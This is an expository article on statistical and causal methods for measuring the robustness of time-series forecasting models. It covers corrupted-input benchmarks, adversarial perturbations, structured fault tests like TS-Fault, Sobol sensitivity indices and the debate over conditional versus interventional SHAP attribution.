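# Causal and statistical ways of measuring how robust forecasting models are

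## What robustness means for a forecasting model

A time-series forecasting model uses the recorded history of a quantity, such as a share price or the load on a power grid, to predict its next values. The model is robust if its forecasts stay good when the record contains faults or when the conditions that produced it change. Developers usually compare models by their average error on data held out from training. A model can have a low average error on this data and still fail badly on a damaged record, so robustness has to be measured separately.

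In *Rating Multi-Modal Time-Series Forecasting Models (MM-TSFM) for Robustness Through a Causal Lens*, Lakkaraju, Kaur and colleagues (2024) give several models the last 80 daily closing prices of a company's shares and have each model predict the next 20. Let X be the 80 known prices, f the model, Ŷ = f(X) its forecast and Y the actual next 20 prices. The residual for each day is Ŷ − Y. If the model predicts $103 and the share closes at $100, the residual is +$3. The mean absolute error, one of several common measures of forecast error, is the average of the residuals without their signs, taken over many days and many windows of 80 prices. On data without faults, this average is the model's clean error.

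A clerk might type 0 where the price was 100. Lakkaraju and colleagues imitate this kind of data-entry error by setting every 80th price to zero, so that each window of 80 contains at least one. A data feed might also jam and repeat Tuesday's price for fifteen trading days. Each repeated value is plausible by itself, and only the run of them looks odd. Both errors are perturbations, which are deliberate or accidental changes to the data a model receives, and neither affects the 20 prices to come.

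Suppose instead that the market really changes because the company loses its largest customer. All 80 recorded prices are correct, but they come from a period whose patterns have ended. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it is used on. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, gives the example of a medical model trained on patients from a few hospitals and then used at many others.

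The right answer in a robustness test depends on whether the disturbance affects only the input data or also the outcome. Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026), in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*, write each test case as a stressed input X̃ with a target Ỹ, where Ỹ = Y if the damage affects only the input window. With a typing error, the tester can therefore keep the true future prices as the target and attribute all the extra error to the model's handling of bad data. After a break in the market, the target itself changes, and part of the extra error may be impossible for any forecaster to avoid. Real emergencies combine both kinds of disturbance. Zhao and colleagues describe how, during Winter Storm Uri in Texas in February 2021, demand for heating broke records while power plants froze and sensors failed together. In the COVID-19 lockdowns, electricity demand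 models made errors several times their usual size because consumption itself had changed.

### Robust to what, and by how much

Suppose the share has traded near $100 for weeks and the eightieth price is $50. If the 50 is a typing error, a good forecast stays near $100. If the company has just announced a fraud, a forecast near $100 will be wrong for the next 20 days. A model that receives only prices gets the same 80 numbers in both cases, so it must give the same forecast and cannot do well in both. It could be robust to typing errors, quick to follow crashes, or a compromise between the two. Calling it "robust" therefore isn't very informative unless we also name the change it is robust to.

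A usable claim of robustness names an output, a class of changes and a tolerance. Hornischer adopts a definition of this kind from earlier philosophical work, in which robustness is the relative stability of a target under specific interventions on something else. For the share-price task, one testable claim is that the mean absolute error over 20 days rises by no more than a tenth when one of the 80 prices becomes zero.

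ISO/IEC's draft standard 24029-3 defines stability as an AI system's ability to keep its output the same under specified perturbations of its input. That suits the clerk's zero but would be a poor goal for a weather model, because the atmosphere is chaotic and small differences in today's measurements should grow into large differences in next week's forecast. Schmidt, Akila and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and reproducibility for data-driven weather forecasting*, therefore want robustness only as long as it does not stop a model from capturing dynamics that really are unstable. A more useful definition of robustness is how well a model keeps its accuracy under a stated class of changes to its inputs or its environment, which allows a forecast to change a great deal if the actual outcome changes with it.

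A forecasting model cannot be perfectly stable everywhere unless it always gives the same answer. This follows from a result Hornischer proves about yes-or-no behaviour, which carries over to forecasts such as whether prices will rise. Suppose that whenever a model predicts a rise for one window of prices, it must also predict a rise for every window within some small fixed distance. If it predicts a rise for any window at all, every other window can be reached from that one in small steps, and the prediction stays the same at each step, so the model predicts a rise for every window. (The proof assumes that any realistic input can be gradually turned into any other, passing only through realistic inputs.) A model that predicts a rise for some windows but not others can therefore be flipped by a tiny perturbation near the boundary between them. Hornischer thinks a probabilistic notion of robustness,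 without the sharp cut-off, is a more promising start.

Legal texts do not supply the missing tolerance. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which Schmidt and colleagues quote, requires developers of high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists robustness separately from accuracy but gives no number to test against.

### Sensitivity and robustness

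Part of this can be settled by measurement and part of it cannot. Giordano, Broderick and Jordan (2018), in *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes*, draw the line clearly, though their subject is Bayesian statistics, where an analyst combines data with prior assumptions. They write α for a number that encodes a prior assumption and E[g] for the estimate that comes out of the analysis. The local sensitivity at a starting value α₀ is the derivative

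S = dE[g]/dα, evaluated at α = α₀.

Two people who correctly compute an estimate's sensitivity to α will get the same value. Whether the estimate is robust also depends on how large a change in α is plausible and how large a change in the estimate is important, both of which Giordano and colleagues treat as matters of judgement. In one of their models, fitted to a large industrial data set, a one-unit change in a single prior parameter moves one estimate by about 0.39 standard deviations. They say this could matter in practice if a one-unit change is plausible.

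The same distinction applies to forecasting. Sensitivity measures how much the output or error changes for a given change in input. If adding $1 to yesterday's price adds 90 cents to tomorrow's forecast, the sensitivity is 0.9. This derivative describes only small changes. To find the effect of the clerk's zero, which is a drop of $100, the tester has to run the model with the zero in the data. Multiplying 0.9 by $100 gives an estimated fall of $90 in the forecast, but the true effect could be almost anything because zero is so far from the other prices.

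In an invented example, model A has an error of $2 on clean windows and $9 on windows that contain a zero, while model B's error rises from $3 to $3.50. The sensitivities of the two errors to this perturbation are therefore $7 and $0.50, but the choice of model also depends on how often the clerk records a zero. If a share p of windows contains one, the average errors are 2 + 7p for A and 3 + 0.5p for B, which are equal at p ≈ 0.15. Below that share, A has the lower average error even though it is more fragile. Each window holds 80 prices, so if errors occur independently, only about one bad price in 480 is enough to spoil 15 percent of windows.

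### One model, many users

These judgements used to be local, because a firm fitted a forecasting model to its own data and knew where the data came from. That has begun to change. According to *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), training one model across many series, instead of a separate model for each, contributed to the top entries in the M4 and M5 forecasting competitions. Researchers then showed that such a model could forecast series outside its training collection, and began training on much larger and more varied collections.

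The result is the time-series foundation model, which developers pretrain once on a large and varied collection of series. A user then supplies the history of a new series and gets a forecast without re-estimating any of the model's parameters, which is usually called zero-shot forecasting. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) compares this to prompting a language model. The models vary widely in size. Khwaja, Woo and colleagues, in *Toto 2.0*, report that the Toto 2.0 family from the software-monitoring company Datadog runs from 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters. Darts, a widely used open-source Python library, now makes four of the models (Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5, TiRex and PatchTST-FM) available through a common interface (Dai, Bader and Gysi, 2026, *Unified Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting*). The statistician Rob Hyndman (2026), in *Evaluating time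 series foundation model claims*, calls these models a real shift in how people produce forecasts, but argues that a general gain in accuracy over well-made statistical models has yet to be demonstrated.

Testing matters more when many organisations rely on the same forecasting model. Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026), in *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*, describe a move from one model per application to one model for many, and warn of the concentration risk this brings. A flaw in a foundation model can hurt a bank, a grid operator and a retailer in the same week, whereas a flaw in a firm's own model hurts only that firm. The users of a foundation model also didn't build it and know little about its weaknesses. *Foundations without Fundamentals* reports that Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto often gave poor zero-shot forecasts for steady trends and plain periodic signals, which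 should be easy to forecast almost perfectly. In the fault benchmark *TS-Fault* (2026), which compared 21 models, three foundation models did well on clean data but lost the most accuracy under faults. Jander and colleagues also note a benefit of concentration, which is that one thorough examination of a shared model can serve all its users.

Foundation models also make distribution shift harder to define. Jander and colleagues observe that the training collections are so large and diverse that it is no longer obvious what a shift is a departure from. Held-out data may also have appeared in training. Hyndman cites Meyer and colleagues, who found that only 6 percent of 401 datasets used across 22 published foundation models had never appeared in any model's training data. A good score on the other 94 percent may partly reflect memorization. Hyndman adds that much of what users would want to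 know, such as how models handle structural breaks or missing values, is rarely reported in public benchmarks.

### Observing and intervening

Suppose a bank finds in its logs that its model's residuals were larger in weeks when the data feed jammed. The jams may have caused the larger errors, or the feed may jam most often on days of frantic trading, when prices are hard to forecast even from a perfect record. The bank cannot separate these two explanations using the logs alone.

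The same puzzle turns up in everyday life. A town spreads grit on its roads on some winter mornings, mostly icy ones. Here are invented figures for 200 mornings, with the average number of accidents per morning:

| | Gritted | Not gritted |
|---|---|---|
| Icy | 4 accidents (90 mornings) | 6 accidents (10 mornings) |
| Mild | 1 accident (10 mornings) | 1 accident (90 mornings) |

Grit prevents two accidents on icy mornings and makes no difference on mild ones. Yet there are on average 3.7 accidents on gritted mornings and 1.5 on the others, so someone who only observes might conclude that grit is dangerous. Ice is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them vary together even if neither affects the other. It leads to both gritting and accidents.

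An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, whatever its usual causes would have done. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(X = x) means setting X to x, as opposed to observing that X has that value. Let X be gritting (1 for yes, 0 for no), Y the number of accidents and Z the weather. Then

E[Y | X = x] = Σ_z E[Y | X = x, Z = z] · P(Z = z | X = x)

E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ_z E[Y | X = x, Z = z] · P(Z = z).

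The two lines differ only in the last factor. The first weights each kind of weather by how common it is among mornings with that gritting decision, and the second by how common it is among all mornings, half of which are icy and half mild. The expected number of accidents is (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 if the town grits every morning and (6 + 1)/2 = 3.5 if it never grits. The average treatment effect is the difference between the two, E[Y | do(X = 1)] − E[Y | do(X = 0)] = −1, so grit prevents one accident per morning on average, although in the raw comparison gritted mornings had 2.2 more accidents. The correction works only if Z includes every common cause of gritting and accidents. If the town decided by coin toss each morning, the weather would no longer influence the gritting, and a plain comparison of averages would estimate the effect without weather data.

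In the bank example, the jammed feed is the treatment, like the grit, forecast error is the outcome, like the accidents, and frantic trading is the confounder, like the ice. The average treatment effect is then the perturbation effect, the average change in a model's error caused by a perturbation, all else equal. Lakkaraju and colleagues build a method for rating models on this effect, with a company's identity or industry as the possible confounder. Jander and colleagues intervene earlier, on the data-generating process, the mechanism that produces the series. They write artificial generators, change one parameter, such as the strength of a trend, while holding the random noise fixed, and record how the model's forecast changes.

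There are two broad approaches to measuring robustness. Statistical methods compare error or output with and without a change, identify which inputs move the forecast most, or find how far the data can drift before the error passes a limit. Causal methods start from a claim about which variables affect which, and estimate what happens when someone sets one of them. The two approaches overlap, because a tester who enters a zero in every window has intervened, whether or not they use do-notation. The questions are therefore how to measure robustness, what causal structure adds to the measurement and when it adds nothing, and whether results that each apply to a particular class of changes and tolerance can be combined into a single rating for buyers to compare models. Giordano and colleagues faced a similar choice for sensitivities and declined to prescribe one summary for all cases.

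## Measuring forecast error on corrupted inputs

The most direct way to measure robustness to bad data is to compare a model's forecast errors on clean and corrupted versions of the same history. The tester takes a clean window of history X whose outcome Y is already known and makes a corrupted copy X̃, for example by setting one price to zero. The model forecasts from both, and the tester scores both forecasts against Y. Only the corruption differs between the two forecasts, so any difference in error comes from it.

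Let L be the model's clean error and A its average error over the damaged copies. Testers report the loss in three ways:

absolute degradation = A − L

robustness ratio = A / L

relative degradation = (A / L − 1) × 100%

If the error rises from $2 to $3, the absolute degradation is $1, the robustness ratio is 1.5 and the relative degradation is 50 percent.

The ratio can mislead when the clean error is small. Suppose model C's error rises from $0.50 to $5.50 and model D's from $5 to $10. Both errors rise by $5, but C's ratio is 11 and D's is 2. C looks far more fragile, although it is more accurate on both clean and damaged windows. In *TS-Fault*, the benchmark of 21 models under faults, two neural networks had similar increases in mean squared error (the average of the squared residuals), 21.1 for N-BEATS and 23.2 for FEDformer. Their ratios were 54.6 and 22.6, because N-BEATS had less than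 half of FEDformer's clean error.

A fault also has settings, such as its size and position, and the tester has to combine the results across them. The average-case risk is the expected error averaged over all settings, and the worst-case risk is the expected error at the most damaging one. The clerk's zero could fall on any of 80 days. If the model's error is $3 when it falls on any of the first 79 and $12 when it falls on the last, the average-case risk is about $3.11 and the worst-case risk is $12. The average is the right measure for occasional typing errors, but a tester worried about tampering needs the worst case.

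If a sensor is noisy, the recorded future Y also contains noise that no model could predict. This noise adds to the error on both clean and damaged windows, which pulls the ratio towards 1. *SynTSBench* (2025), a benchmark of artificial signals, therefore scores each forecast separately against the noisy record and the true signal, which is not available in real data.

### Noise and missing values

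The simplest perturbation adds independent random noise to every value in the history, usually from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. In *EIDOS*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested three foundation models this way: their own EIDOS, Chronos-2 and Moirai 2. They added noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.8 times that of the series to the inputs of GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark with 97 forecasting tasks. They measured error with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole range of outcomes a model predicts with the value that occurred, and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number. They divided each score by that of a forecast that repeats the previous season's values, so lower is better and 1 means no improvement on that simple method.

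| Noise level | EIDOS | Chronos-2 | Moirai 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 0.547 | 0.481 | 0.515 |
| 0.2 | 0.581 | 0.523 | 0.581 |
| 0.4 | 0.621 | 0.583 | 0.657 |
| 0.6 | 0.668 | 0.653 | 0.724 |
| 0.8 | 0.720 | 0.725 | 0.797 |
| Robustness ratio at 0.8 (own calculation) | 1.32 | 1.51 | 1.55 |

EIDOS is markedly more stable under noise when measured by the ratio, as Zhou and colleagues conclude, but Chronos-2 starts with so much less error that it stays more accurate at every noise level up to 0.6. Linear interpolation between 0.6 and 0.8 puts the crossing point at about 0.75 (own calculation), so EIDOS is the better choice only if the noise is at least three quarters as large as the series' own variation. Even at 0.8, its error is only 0.005 lower, and the test used a single random seed. Results were similar for random spikes eight standard deviations high. Chronos-2 had the lower error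 when spikes hit up to 10 percent of the values, the two models were level at 15 percent, and EIDOS had the lower error at 20 percent.

Forecast error can fall as input noise increases. In *Towards Robust Time Series Learning via Capacity-Centric Modulation* (2026), the error of the neural model Informer peaks at medium noise and then falls, while the error of Crossformer, another neural model, falls throughout. The models were also trained on corrupted histories, so the curves reflect training as well as testing. The slope of error against noise is a poor measure of robustness by itself.

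When values are missing, the tester has to decide what to give the model instead, such as a zero, an estimate, or a marker showing that the value is absent. In *t₀*, Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) tested foundation models that accept missing values directly. They removed between 10 and 75 percent of the history in 12 GIFT-Eval tasks, either at scattered points or in solid blocks that imitate a sensor outage, and gave every model the same gaps. With three quarters of the points missing at random, the robustness ratio was 1.56 for their own t0-alpha, 1.50 for TiRex and 1.27 for Chronos-2. On a series of COVID deaths it was between 4.4 and 6.5, because too little history remained.

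Blocks of missing steps did less damage than scattered gaps to all three models at every rate, which the team had not expected. The team's explanation is that the models read a series in patches of consecutive steps (32 in t0-alpha), so scattered gaps damage every patch while blocks leave most patches whole. Part of Chronos-2's advantage came from the test set-up, where it forecast a dataset's series jointly and could use one series where another had a gap.

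Other methods cope worse with blocks of missing values. In a case study in *CoIFNet* (2025), iTransformer, a neural forecaster, and BRITS, a method designed for missing values, both lose the pattern of the series after long gaps. *Are Time-Indexed Foundation Models the Future of Time Series Imputation?* (2025) studies gap filling rather than forecasting. It reports that drawing a straight line across each gap competes well with foundation models when the missing points are scattered, but does badly on day-long gaps.

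Filling in missing values before forecasting can raise or lower a model's error. On traffic data with 40 percent of values missing, *Revisiting Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Missing Values* (2025) reports that the same filling step raised the mean absolute error of the TimeXer model from 0.125 to 0.135 but lowered that of DLinear from 0.156 to 0.148. An error score on data with missing values therefore reflects both the model and how it handles the gaps.

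### Adversarial perturbations

Random faults rarely hit a model's weakest point. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input that an attacker chooses in order to do as much damage as possible. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, write the attacker's problem as

maximise ℓ(f(X + δ), y) over δ,

where ℓ is the error, δ is the change to the history, and the attacker may alter only a certain share of the values, each by no more than a fixed amount. The attacker doesn't know the future, so y is the model's own clean forecast, and the aim is to push the new forecast as far from it as possible. With full access to the model, the attacker can compute which small change to each value increases ℓ fastest. Otherwise the attacker has to submit inputs and search by trial and error.

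Such a search gives only a lower bound on the worst case, because a better attack might do more harm. Averaged over several attack strengths, the full-access attack added 15 to 49 times the clean error to TimesFM's forecasts, depending on the dataset, while the trial-and-error attack added 1 to 4 times. For TimeMoE, another foundation model, trial and error did more harm than the full-access attack on all eight datasets, adding up to 1.6 times the clean error compared with at most 0.8 times. Zhang and colleagues suspect that TimeMoE's design, which sends each input through only some of the model's parts, interferes with the calculation the full-access attack relies on. A tester who ran only that attack would have overestimated TimeMoE's robustness.

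The error an attack causes depends on the dataset as much as on the attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) tests one type of forecaster with input changes designed to evade a detector. The mean absolute error rose from 0.012 to 0.069 on San Francisco traffic but only from 379.1 to 380.3 on US births. With a different detector, however, the error on births was 379.5 under one attack and 922.4 under another.

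Adversarial tests can also give the attacker too much freedom. Forecasting systems run repeatedly on overlapping windows, so the same reading appears in many of them. A test may change that reading differently in each window, but someone who tampers with the sensor changes it once for all of them. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) therefore requires the change at each moment to be the same in every window that contains it. Even then, an adversarial test measures how much damage is possible within a perturbation budget, not how likely an ordinary fault is to cause that damage.

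### The case for structured faults

A data feed can jam and repeat one price for fifteen days, a fault that is neither random noise nor an attack. A tester can't reproduce it by adding independent Gaussian noise to a series, because the chance of fifteen identical readings in a row is zero, however strong the noise.

Zhao and colleagues generalise this point in their position paper. Real failures begin, peak and fade over time. They can break the usual relation between two variables while each still looks normal. One emergency can both change the system and disable its sensors, and an error in one component can spread to others. Independent noise cannot reproduce these patterns, because they require values to depend on one another. Zhao and colleagues therefore propose scenario-grounded stress testing, in which the tester corrupts each window using an explicit rule with settings an engineer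 can interpret, such as the length of an outage, and publishes these settings along with the error.

They give two further reasons for testing on corrupted inputs. A foundation model may have been trained on the clean test series, but it cannot have been trained on a copy that the tester has just corrupted. Power grid operators also need to know the conditions under which a forecast fails, and an average error does not show them.

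The argument holds for fully independent noise, but the gap in earlier testing is narrower than the argument implies, because the solid blocks of missing data in the t0-alpha test already have structure in time.

Zhao and colleagues also respond to the objection that larger models will have been trained on enough past disasters to cope with the next one. They reply that the next failure may be unlike any on record, and that success on old disasters doesn't show whether a model has understood them or memorized them. Another objection is that invented scenarios are less realistic than historical ones. They reply that records of real failures are scarce, and that a scenario is realistic if it has the right structure, wherever it came from. This is reasonable, but the tester must still show that the structure and size of the invented fault are right.

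The last objection is that developers will tune their models to the published settings. The proposed defence is to hold back some combinations of settings for the final test. That would detect a model tuned to particular settings, but not one tuned to the published types of fault in general.

### How TS-Fault works

*TS-Fault*, released in June 2026 by a team that includes the position paper's three authors, applies the same idea. Each test window has 336 steps of history and 96 steps to forecast. A fault operator is a rule that damages the clean history, given settings such as the fault's onset, duration and size, and leaves the 96 future steps unchanged.

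A fault in a flat, uninformative stretch might do nothing, so the benchmark first looks for a critical window within the history. It gives each candidate stretch W the score

S(W) = λ₁S_cp + λ₂S_per + λ₃S_var + λ₄S_pred,

where the λs are weights that differ between types of fault. To compute S_cp, the benchmark fits a simple predictor to each half of the stretch and tests it on the other half. Large errors suggest that the series changes there. S_per is high near a peak or trough of the main cycle, and S_var is high where the series is volatile. For S_pred, the benchmark hides the stretch from a reference model and measures how far that model's forecast moves. It then picks one of the top-scoring stretches at random. The stretch matters to the reference model, but not necessarily to the model under test.

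The first two of the four fault modes are observation-level faults, which damage readings without changing the system. The other two are mechanism-level faults, which make the history look as if the system had changed.

- In a time-warped shock, one series has a brief spike, burst or shift, and the operator then moves or stretches the event in time, as a faulty data buffer might.
- In a dependency-fracture shock, several related series react to a common event, but with the wrong delay, strength or direction.
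- In regime-transition missingness, the trend, cycle and volatility of a series change from some point onwards, and blocks of data go missing around the change.
- In a cascading failure, a sensor drifts, sticks or saturates, its error spreads to other series after a delay, and those series then lose data as well.

Each mode has five difficulty levels. For regime-transition missingness, a higher level means a larger change that is closer to the forecast, and more missing data, with gaps clustered more tightly around the change. Six datasets, four modes and five levels give 120 configurations, each with 20 pairs of clean and damaged windows, for a total of 2,400 pairs. The 21 models range from a naive forecast, which repeats the last value, to three foundation models. The foundation models forecast zero-shot, while the other neural networks were trained for at most ten passes over each dataset.

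### What TS-Fault found

Observation-level faults did little harm. The median relative degradation was about 3.7 percent for time-warped shocks and 0.1 percent for dependency fractures, and no model's median exceeded 18 percent in either mode. Under mechanism-level faults, the medians were about 18,000 percent for regime changes and 1,400 percent for cascades. *TS-Fault* defines a catastrophic failure as a robustness ratio of 10 or more. It counted 884 of these failures, 537 under regime changes (86 percent of the combinations of model and configuration in that mode) and 347 under cascades (56 percent).

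| Model | Clean error | Error under faults | Robustness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM (foundation) | 0.516 | 162.7 | 555 |
| Chronos (foundation) | 0.613 | 165.6 | 513 |
| Moirai (foundation) | 0.682 | 153.1 | 366 |
| N-BEATS | 0.449 | 21.6 | 54.6 |
| LSTM | 0.733 | 0.780 | 1.07 |
| Naive | 1.238 | 129.5 | 105.7 |

The errors are mean squared errors over all modes and levels. Each ratio is an average of the ratios for individual datasets, so it differs from the quotient of the two columns. N-BEATS had the lowest clean error of all 21 models. The three foundation models ranked 2nd, 11th and 13th on clean data and had the three worst ratios. LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads a series one step at a time, ranked 14th on clean data but lost almost no accuracy on corrupted inputs.

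Across all models, the rank correlation between clean accuracy and robustness was −0.544 (p = 0.011), where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. Part of this negative correlation arises because the robustness ranking uses relative degradation, which divides by the clean error. If a fault added the same amount to every model's error, the most accurate model would rank as the least robust. When the models are ranked by mean absolute degradation instead, the correlation is about 0.04 (own calculation). Other choices of summary also change the ranking. The results therefore support the claim that clean accuracy is a poor guide to robustness under these faults, but not the stronger claim that more accurate models are more fragile.

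Ranking models separately within each fault mode, once by clean error and once by error under faults, avoids this problem. The two rankings almost agree for time-warped shocks (a correlation of 0.93) and dependency fractures (0.95), which is inevitable because these faults have little effect. For regime changes and cascades, the correlations are only 0.03 and 0.06, so the clean ranking does not help predict which model will have the lowest error under those faults.

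### How far the choice of faults decides the result

The naive forecast only repeats the last value of the history, so its extra error on corrupted inputs reflects how far the fault has moved that value. Nearly all of this extra error comes from regime changes and cascades. Under those two modes, its mean squared error works out at about 258, compared with 1.24 on clean data. This implies that the last value moves by roughly 16 units, about 14 times the naive forecast's usual error. Even at the mildest difficulty level, it moves by between 4 and 5 units (own calculations). Any model that follows the recent level of a series will go wrong by a similar amount. In many control rooms, a simple check for implausible readings would probably catch such an input before anyone used the forecast.

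*TS-Fault* attributes LSTM's ratio of 1.07 to the way such networks smooth their memory of a series, which dilutes a fault. Another likely reason is that an LSTM's internal signals pass through functions that level off, which limits how much an extreme input can change the forecast. Neither explanation requires the network to detect the fault. Even a model that always gave the same forecast would have a ratio of exactly 1.

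The comparison between observation-level and mechanism-level faults has a similar weakness. A time-warped shock is brief and usually leaves the last value unchanged, while a regime change continues to the end of the history. Each mode also has its own difficulty scale, so level three of one need not match level three of another. The large gap between the modes may therefore reflect the size and timing of the faults as much as the difference between a bad reading and a changed system. A fairer comparison would shift the last value by the same amount in every mode.

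Structure alone evidently does not make a fault harmful. The shaped shocks raised the typical error by under 4 percent, while Gaussian noise at level 0.4 raised Chronos-2's error by 21 percent (own calculation) in the EIDOS test. However, the two tests use different models and error measures. How robust foundation models appear also depends on the fault. Under time-warped shocks, Moirai performed 2 percent worse, Chronos 3 percent and TimesFM 8 percent, while PatchTST, a smaller network trained on each dataset, performed 13 percent worse.

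The benchmark paper lists four limitations: the faults were constructed instead of taken from incident logs; the weights for the critical window and the difficulty scale were fixed in advance; the data cover only energy, electricity load and climate; and the training was short. The paper argues that other weights would not restore the clean ranking, because it breaks down too completely under mechanism-level faults. That may be so, but changing the weights would not necessarily make the faults smaller.

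Leaving the future values unchanged matters most when the corruption is a regime change. The corrupted history shows a new trend, but the target still follows the old one, so a model that picks up the new trend scores worse for doing so. Tests that intervene on the data-generating process can address whether a changed history should change the forecast. Jander and colleagues propose such tests partly because corrupting inputs cannot expose a model's failures on clean inputs.

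## Sensitivity analysis: which inputs move the forecast

Sensitivity analysis measures how strongly a model's output depends on each input. This is easy to see for a naive forecast, which depends only on the last value of the history, but much harder to see for a neural network. The analysis needs only the model and some realistic inputs, so a tester can apply it before the outcomes are known.

### Derivatives and shares of variance

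The simplest measure is local sensitivity, the derivative of the forecast with respect to one input. The tester adds a small amount h to that input, runs the model again and divides the change in the forecast by h:

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ [f(x₁, …, xᵢ + h, …, x_d) − f(x₁, …, x_d)] / h.

For a linear forecaster, the derivative of the forecast with respect to each input is the same everywhere. *TempShap* (2026) uses this fact to check attribution methods on the linear model DLinear, where the exact contribution of each past value is its derivative times its distance from a chosen baseline. In a nonlinear model, the derivative can change from one window to the next. Giordano and colleagues note that ideally one would find the extremes of the output over all plausible settings, but this is usually intractable, so the derivative is a practical substitute.

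Global sensitivity analysis lets all inputs vary over their realistic range and divides the variance of the forecast among them. The usual measures are the Sobol indices, which Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, define as follows. Ŷ is the forecast and X₋ᵢ stands for all inputs except Xᵢ:

first-order index: Sᵢ = Var(E[Ŷ | Xᵢ]) / Var(Ŷ)

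total index: Tᵢ = E[Var(Ŷ | X₋ᵢ)] / Var(Ŷ).

The first-order index measures how much the forecast, averaged over all the other inputs, varies as Xᵢ changes. The total index measures how much the forecast still varies, on average, when all the other inputs are fixed. If the inputs are independent, any difference between the two indices comes from interactions. For example, if Ŷ = X₁X₂ and the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, each total index is 1, but each first-order index is 0 because the average forecast is 0 whatever value one input is fixed at.

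Suppose Ŷ = 3X₁ + X₂, where the inputs are independent and each has a variance of 1. The variance of the forecast is 9 + 1 = 10, so the first-order Sobol indices are 0.9 and 0.1. The total indices are the same because the inputs do not interact. If X₂ had a variance of 9, the two indices would be equal, although the derivatives would still be 3 and 1. A Sobol index therefore depends on how much each input normally varies as well as on the model. It is a poor guide to the effect of a price that a clerk enters as zero, because zero lies far outside the normal range of prices.

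To estimate the indices for independent inputs, the tester draws two separate samples of N input vectors, A and B. For each input i, the tester makes a hybrid sample Cᵢ by copying A and replacing input i with its value from B. A and Cᵢ then differ only in input i, while B and Cᵢ have only input i in common. This gives

Sᵢ ≈ Cov(f(B), f(Cᵢ)) / Var(Ŷ)

Tᵢ ≈ mean of [f(A) − f(Cᵢ)]² / (2 Var(Ŷ)).

In the example, the forecasts from A and C₁ differ by 3 times the difference between two independent draws of X₁. The mean square of this gap is 18, and 18/20 = 0.9, as expected. The procedure takes N(d + 2) runs for d inputs, or 82,000 forecasts for a window of 80 prices and N = 1,000. For slow models, Iooss and Prieur recommend fitting a fast approximation to a limited number of runs and analysing that. On a standard test function with three inputs, an approximation built from 200 runs gave accurate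 sensitivity estimates, but the estimates quickly lost precision with only 100 or 50 runs.

### Correlated inputs

Suppose a model that forecasts electricity demand receives the temperature at two nearby weather stations, but uses only the first, so that Ŷ = 3X₁. Both temperatures have mean 0 and variance 1 after rescaling, they follow a joint Gaussian distribution, and their correlation is 0.8. The variance of the forecast is 9. On days when station 2 reports x₂, station 1 reports 0.8x₂ on average, so

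E[Ŷ | X₂ = x₂] = 3 × 0.8x₂ = 2.4x₂.

The variance of 2.4X₂ is 5.76, and 5.76/9 = 0.64. Station 2 gets a first-order index of 0.64 even though the model ignores it. If the tester sets station 2's reading from outside, station 1 keeps its usual distribution and

E[Ŷ | do(X₂ = x₂)] = 0 for every x₂,

so station 2's share under intervention is 0.

| Measure | Station 1 (used) | Station 2 (ignored) |
|---|---|---|
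| First-order index | 1 | 0.64 |
| Total index | 0.36 | 0 |
| Shapley effect | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Share under intervention | 1 | 0 |

The statistical and interventional indices differ only in how they average over the other inputs. The conditional average uses the distribution of those inputs given Xᵢ = x, while the interventional average uses their ordinary distribution, as in the example of the gritted roads. If the inputs are independent, these distributions are identical, so the causal distinction doesn't change the calculation. If they are correlated, the first-order index shows how well an observer who knows station 2's reading can guess the forecast, but not what happens when station 2's sensor breaks.

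The total index is correctly zero for station 2, but it is only 0.36 for station 1, the one input the model uses, because station 1 varies little once station 2 is known. The first-order indices add up to 1.64 and the total indices to 0.36. *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) warns that both can happen when inputs are dependent. Shapley effects, which average an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could become known, always add up to 1, but they still assign about a third of that total to station 2, which the model doesn't use.

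The choice also affects how the tester samples the inputs. Swapping one input between samples is an intervention, because it breaks that input's link with the others. On the two stations, the formula for Tᵢ with swapped samples would give the interventional answer, 1 and 0. To estimate the conditional indices, the tester has to fix some inputs, draw the others many times from their distribution given those values, and repeat this for many fixed values. That requires a model of how the inputs depend on one another.

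### The dispute over attribution

Feature attribution assigns each input a share of the gap between a single forecast and the average forecast. The popular software package SHAP does this with Shapley values from game theory. It reveals the inputs one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected forecast, and averages these changes over all possible orders. At each step, it fills in the inputs that are still hidden by drawing them either from their distribution given the known inputs (conditional attribution) or from their distribution regardless of the known inputs (interventional attribution).

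The 2017 paper that introduced SHAP defined the values conditionally and used the interventional version as a convenient approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the interventional version is the right one. In their example, the model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, and the two inputs are always equal, each being 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. Suppose both are 1. Learning x₂ first raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, and learning it second changes nothing. The conditional Shapley value of x₂ is the average of these two changes, 1/4, even though the model never uses x₂. Its interventional value is 0.

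The wider argument distinguishes a property of the world, such as the temperature at station 2, from the number entered into the program. The numbers entered cause the program's output, whatever causes the weather. A tester can therefore compute how changing them affects the forecast without any causal knowledge of the world. This does not show how actual demand would change if station 2 became warmer.

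Janzing and colleagues also compared the two versions on linear models, where the interventional values had smaller errors. But they defined an input's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is exactly the interventional value for a linear model. The experiments therefore show that the conditional method gives a different answer, but not which question is better to ask.

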